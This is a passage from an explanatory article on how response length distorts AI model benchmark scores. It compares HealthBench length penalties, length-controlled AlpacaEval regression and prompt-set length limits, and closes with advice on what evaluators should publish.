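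| Model | Mean characters | Score | Adjusted score | Rank before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 1 → 8 |
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2 → 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 3 → 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 4 → 2= |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 5 → 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 6 → 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 7 → 2= |
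| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 8 → 6 |

The model with the highest raw score has the lowest adjusted score. GPT-5.6 Sol gains 1.4 points for brevity and moves from seventh place to joint second. It scores 2.8 points below GPT-5.5 before the length adjustment but slightly above it afterward, and OpenAI describes the result as flat.

On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment lowers all eight scores but leaves their order unchanged. Sol scored 64.1 with 3,228 characters, and GPT-5.5 scored 57.2 with 3,818. When a model scores higher with shorter answers, we can tell that it did better on that test without adjusting for length.

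OpenAI's prompts don't mention the penalty to the models. That suits a test of default behavior, because users don't mention one either. But GPT-5.1 might have written 2,000 characters if asked, so its score of 50.9 doesn't show how well it would do at that length. The developers know the formula, so they can train a model to leave out anything that adds less than 2.99 points per 500 characters.

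The formula also scores very short answers too high. Without an additional rule, a blank answer that earned no rubric points would get 12 points on HealthBench and almost 16 on HealthBench Hard, where Sol's adjusted score is only 33.1.

### Comparing adjusted scores from different companies

Other evaluators have adopted the method. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, and Anthropic gives both raw and adjusted scores in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. That makes it tempting to put the two companies' figures side by side:

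| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Raw score | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| HealthBench | Adjusted score | 57.8 | 57.0 |
| HealthBench | Mean characters | About 3,600 | 1,764 |
| HealthBench Professional | Raw score | 73.4 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional | Adjusted score | 59.8 | 60.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | Mean characters | About 6,600 | 3,228 |

The lengths for Claude Opus 5 are calculated from its length penalties, assuming Anthropic used the same rates as OpenAI's card. On HealthBench Professional, the length adjustment lowered the model's score by 13.6 points. At 1.47 points per 500 characters, its answers would have averaged about 4,600 characters over the neutral point.

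Claude Opus 5 leads by 9 to 12 points on the raw scores, but the two models are about level on the adjusted ones. Neither comparison is reliable, because the companies ran the tests differently. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, while HealthBench's standard grader is GPT-4.1, according to *ClinConsensus*. A stricter or more lenient grader could easily produce a gap of a point or two. Anthropic also ran its models at maximum effort and averaged five trials, while OpenAI's table of health results doesn't give an effort level.

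The same model's adjusted score can differ by about 8 points between test set-ups. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives Sol an adjusted score of 41.2 on HealthBench Hard, against 33.1 in OpenAI's card. Length can't explain the difference, because Sol's answers averaged about 1,700 characters in both tests and the formula was the same. The report's tests used non-thinking mode, which would normally lower a score, so the grader or some other part of the set-up is the more likely cause.

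Comparing scores from a single set-up is more reliable. In the KMed tests, Sol's adjusted score was 1.3 points higher than Claude Opus 5's on HealthBench Professional and 9.2 points higher on HealthBench Hard. Those results cover only the non-thinking mode, so they don't show which model is better at full effort.

The same tests contain a more extreme reversal than the one in OpenAI's table. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's raw score was about 42 and Sol's about 39, estimated from their adjusted scores and approximate response lengths. The length penalty reduced KMed-31B's score to 25.3, 16 points below Sol's adjusted score.

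### Estimating the effect of length by regression

With a fixed penalty, someone has to choose the rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the effect of length from the grader's choices. AlpacaEval was a popular benchmark of 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compared the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate was the average probability that the grader preferred the tested model.

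Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula:

probability of a win = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. The three terms are:

model term = θ(model) − θ(baseline)

length term = φ × tanh(difference in length ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

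instruction term = (ψ(model) − ψ(baseline)) × γ

Here θ stands for general quality, φ for how strongly length affects the grader's choice for this pair of models, γ for the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ for how a model responds to that difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so an answer two standard deviations longer than the baseline's gets only about a quarter more benefit than an answer one standard deviation longer.

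After fitting the formula, they set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 on one question, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the predicted chance of a win is logistic(0.41), or 60%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.2), or 45%.

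To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked several models to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The adjustment made the win rates much less sensitive to these instructions:

| Model | Concise: raw → adjusted | Standard: raw → adjusted | Detailed: raw → adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
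| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

The ranking still depended on the prompt after the adjustment for length. Mixtral's adjusted score is 1.4 points ahead of GPT-4's with the concise prompt, but 6.5 behind with the standard one and 10.6 behind with the detailed one. The 1.4-point lead could be due to chance, but the change between prompts is less likely to be. GPT-4 may have left out useful content when asked to be concise, which a correction for length can't restore.

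Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This is modest support for the method, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may have biases of their own.

Dubois and colleagues also found a way to inflate the adjusted score. Someone could cut a model's answers to a few characters each, leaving intact only the very good ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict excellent results at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave a raw win rate of 3.7% but an adjusted one of 25.9%. They limited how much the length term could explain, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

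Simpler corrections had problems too. One averages two win rates, one for questions on which the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for questions on which it was shorter. The same trick raised that score by 40.8 points. Another correction divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It was less affected by the trick than the regression was, but it was more sensitive to requests for concise or detailed answers, and its results no longer behave like win rates.

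### When answers of the right length don't exist

A regression can estimate how a model would do at the baseline's length only if the model sometimes writes answers near that length. If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the regression extrapolates to lengths where there is no data.

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, suspected that this had distorted one of their results. They trained many versions of a small Llama 3 model. One version's answers grew by 1,883 characters on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. Another version's answers grew by only 520 characters, and its win rate rose by 5.1 points. On the June 2024 edition of MixEval-Hard, whose questions have known answers, the first version improved by at most 2.5 points and the second by as much as 7.7. The second version also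 improved more on the August edition, but the gap was much smaller (5.95 points against 5.05).

The two tests measure different things, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the adjustment failed. But the concern is sound, and AlpacaEval didn't check for it. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest asking a model for shorter or longer answers when its usual answers don't cover the range of lengths. An evaluator can start by counting how many of each model's answers are shorter or longer than the reference length. If nearly all are shorter, or nearly all are longer, the adjusted score is mostly a guess.

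OpenAI's penalty has a related weakness because it assumes that 500 characters are worth the same for every model and at every length. In the pilot on the hospital question, the answer gained about 13 points per 100 words at first and only about 4 later. The penalty can't extrapolate badly from a particular model's data, though, because it doesn't estimate anything about that model.

A second criticism comes from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University. They gave a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters a range of word limits, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval varied between 23% and 29%. They conclude that developers can still manipulate the adjusted score by choosing how long the answers are. Part of the change may reflect content quality, since very short answers have to leave things out. Either way, a six-point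 gap between two models on that benchmark could come from the length each was asked to write.

### Putting the limit in the prompt

The Meta and New York University researchers argue that many questions have no correct length. A good answer to a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could be a few sentences or several pages long. The researchers therefore put a length limit in the prompt and made following it part of the score.

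Their benchmark, AlpacaEval-LI, uses 802 of the AlpacaEval instructions and adds "Answer the following instruction using [N] words or less" to each. For each instruction, they collected answers from three strong models and used the shortest as the baseline and to set the word limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically. An AI grader, which isn't shown the length instruction, compares the other answers with the baseline.

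These models are now old, but the results show how much such a rule can change a ranking:

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit | Length-controlled win rate on the original test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% | 34.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% | 55.0% |
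| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% | 32.7% |

Llama 3 70B comes first because it stayed within the limit nine times out of ten. The fourth column shows each win rate divided by the share of answers within the limit, since only those answers could win. On that measure GPT-4o leads and Llama 3 70B is fourth, the same order as on the original test. The comparison is imperfect because each model met the limit on a different set of questions, perhaps the easier ones.

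The single win rate is right for a form that rejects any answer over its limit. For most other uses, counting an answer as a loss because it is one word over is too harsh, and an evaluator should report compliance and quality separately. The tests also didn't include instructions such as "write at least 100 words". Making short answers lose automatically would be a poor way to test a minimum, because a model could avoid the automatic loss by padding its answer.

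People who build summarizers faced this problem earlier, because a longer summary can cover more of the original text. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites work from 2017 onwards on systems that control the length of their summaries, so that summarizers can be compared at the same length. Agreeing on a length is easier for a summary than for an answer to an open question, because most people who ask for a summary know roughly how much they want to read.

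### How an adjustment can remove real content

Neither a regression on length nor a slope from a pilot, such as the one on Med Evidence Bench, can separate a grader's length bias from the extra content in longer answers. A correction based on either will deduct points for correct and useful content.

The hospital example makes this easy to see, because its imaginary grader gives no credit for length. At six characters per word, including spaces, OpenAI's three larger rates give these scores for models X, Y and Z:

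| Answer | Words | Raw score | Adjusted at 1.47 | Adjusted at 2.99 | Adjusted at 3.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, bare prompt | 300 | 60 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Y, bare prompt | 900 | 75 | 65.0 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| X, 900-word minimum | 900 | 85 | 75.0 | 64.7 | 58.3 |
| Z, bare prompt | 400 | 85 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 81.9 |

With the bare prompt, Y covers three more preparations than X. The answers are the same in every column, but Y scores higher than X at the lowest rate and lower at the other two, although none of its lead came from a biased grader. At the highest rate, X's 300-word plan scores higher than its own 900-word plan, which includes five more things the hospital needs.

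To correct only for the grader's bias, an evaluator can take the correction rate from a padding test. If adding 450 words of padding raises scores by 1.8 points on average, the evaluator would subtract 0.4 points per 100 words. If padding has no effect, no correction is needed. The HealthBench rate, by comparison, is about 3.6 points per 100 English words.

Reading time is still a good argument for a larger penalty. At 250 words a minute, 500 characters take about 20 seconds to read, so the HealthBench formula equates 20 seconds of reading with 3 points. That may be reasonable for a patient with a simple question. A manager preparing for a power cut would probably spend more than two extra minutes to learn about five missing preparations.

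A penalty of this kind is a judgment about what readers want, and the evaluator should describe it that way instead of calling it a correction for bias. The case for it is strongest on public leaderboards, where developers train models to score well. At the HealthBench rate, the penalty for the growth in answer length during Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run would be 22 points, which would remove much of the incentive to write more. A penalty also works well for Z, which is complete and brief and keeps nearly all of its score.

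### Adjusting, setting a length or showing a curve

Adjustment is most useful when the answers already exist, the models chose their own lengths and those lengths overlap. It works best when reported alongside the raw scores. If the ranking is the same before and after adjustment, length probably isn't the main reason for it. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should say so and try another adjustment rate before naming a winner.

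Adjusting scores for length makes little sense when the prompt sets a minimum length. With a 900-word minimum, every model that follows the instruction loses about 20 points at the HealthBench rate, and a model that ignores it loses less. Adjustment is also wrong for a safety test that measures whether a model can give dangerous help. Someone trying to misuse a model won't mind reading 2,000 words, so deducting points for length would make the model look safer than it is.

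When the real task has a length requirement, the evaluator should state it in the prompt. Every model then receives the same requirement, and nobody has to estimate how an answer would have scored at a different length. Stating a length in the prompt also works better than adjusting scores with a formula when the models' default lengths hardly overlap, provided the models follow the instruction closely enough.

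A curve is the better choice when readers will want answers of different lengths, or when nobody knows yet what length they will want. The evaluator runs every model with three or four length requirements and plots average completeness against the median number of words. Suppose a further run shows that Y meets 13 criteria in 300 words:

| Model | At 300 words | At 900 words |
|---|---|---|
| X | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
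| Y | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

If both models improve steadily between these points, their lines cross at about 500 words. Y is better for a short plan and X for a long one, and a single adjusted score would not show that. Real curves usually flatten as answers get longer, so testing at 500 or 600 words would be a useful check. Each model's line should run only from its shortest answer to its longest.

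Each point also needs an interval that shows how much it depends on the choice of questions. The prompts differ in more than length, so the plot should label each point with its prompt. OpenAI's card similarly plots curves over several reasoning-effort settings instead of relying on one score. Curves require more answers, but for two models and 100 questions, adding one length requirement with three runs takes only 600 more.

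### What to publish

A reader should be able to repeat the comparison and to recalculate the result with a different view of length. That requires:

- The exact prompts, including system prompts, the length requirement, the rubric and the grader's instructions, with the model versions, reasoning settings, token limits and dates.
- The length of the visible answers for each model and prompt. The median and the range that contains the middle 80% are more informative than the mean alone, but readers also need the mean to check a penalty like OpenAI's.
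- The share of answers that met the length requirement, and the number that were empty, refused or cut off, with the cause where the evaluator knows it.
- Raw scores as well as any adjusted ones. The formula, the neutral length and the source of the rate should be there too, along with the result at one other rate.
- Results under at least two length conditions, usually the bare prompt and one length requirement.
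- The decisions the evaluator made before running the final questions, such as the main comparison, the rate and the rule for excluding answers, and a list of anything that changed afterwards.

If the questions aren't confidential, the evaluator should also release the answers and the verdict on each criterion. Others can then apply their own length penalty or test whether the grader treats padding as content.

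The summary also needs to mention length, because many people will read nothing else. Naming a winner would be simpler, but a hospital could act on a summary like this one for the first two models: "With no length requirement, Y covered 75% of the required content and X covered 60%, but Y's answers were three times as long. When the prompt asked for at least 900 words, X covered 85% and Y covered 75%."

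### Signs that length has distorted a comparison

Many published comparisons leave out some of this information. A few signs suggest that length may have affected the result:

| Sign | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The report gives no answer lengths | The winner may simply have written more. If the report gives raw and adjusted scores and the formula is known, a reader can work out the mean lengths. |
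| The order changes after adjustment | The result depends on the penalty, as it did for KMed-31B and Sol. |
| One model's answers are all far longer or shorter than the reference length | The adjusted score describes answers that the model never wrote. |
| The report gives only adjusted scores | The penalty may have removed real content, and readers can't see how much. |
| The scores come from different companies' reports | The grader, effort setting or prompts may explain more of the gap than the models do. |
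| A new version scores lower and writes much less | The default style may have changed more than the ability. |
| The rubric only rewards additions | Extra guesses and disclaimers can raise the score without lowering it anywhere else. |
| The prompt asks for detail, but the headline is about everyday use | Users who ask a bare question may get shorter and less complete answers. |
| Many of one model's answers stop abruptly | A token limit or filter may have removed content that the model would have included. |
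| The evaluator dropped answers of the wrong length | The remaining questions may be easier for the model that missed the requirement more often. |

Any of these can appear even when the ranking is correct. The quickest check is to read both answers against the rubric for twenty questions on which the winner scored higher. If the winner's extra points come from content that a reader would miss if it were cut, its lead is real, even if its answers are longer. If they come from disclaimers and repetition, the evaluator should fix the rubric or the grader before adjusting any scores.
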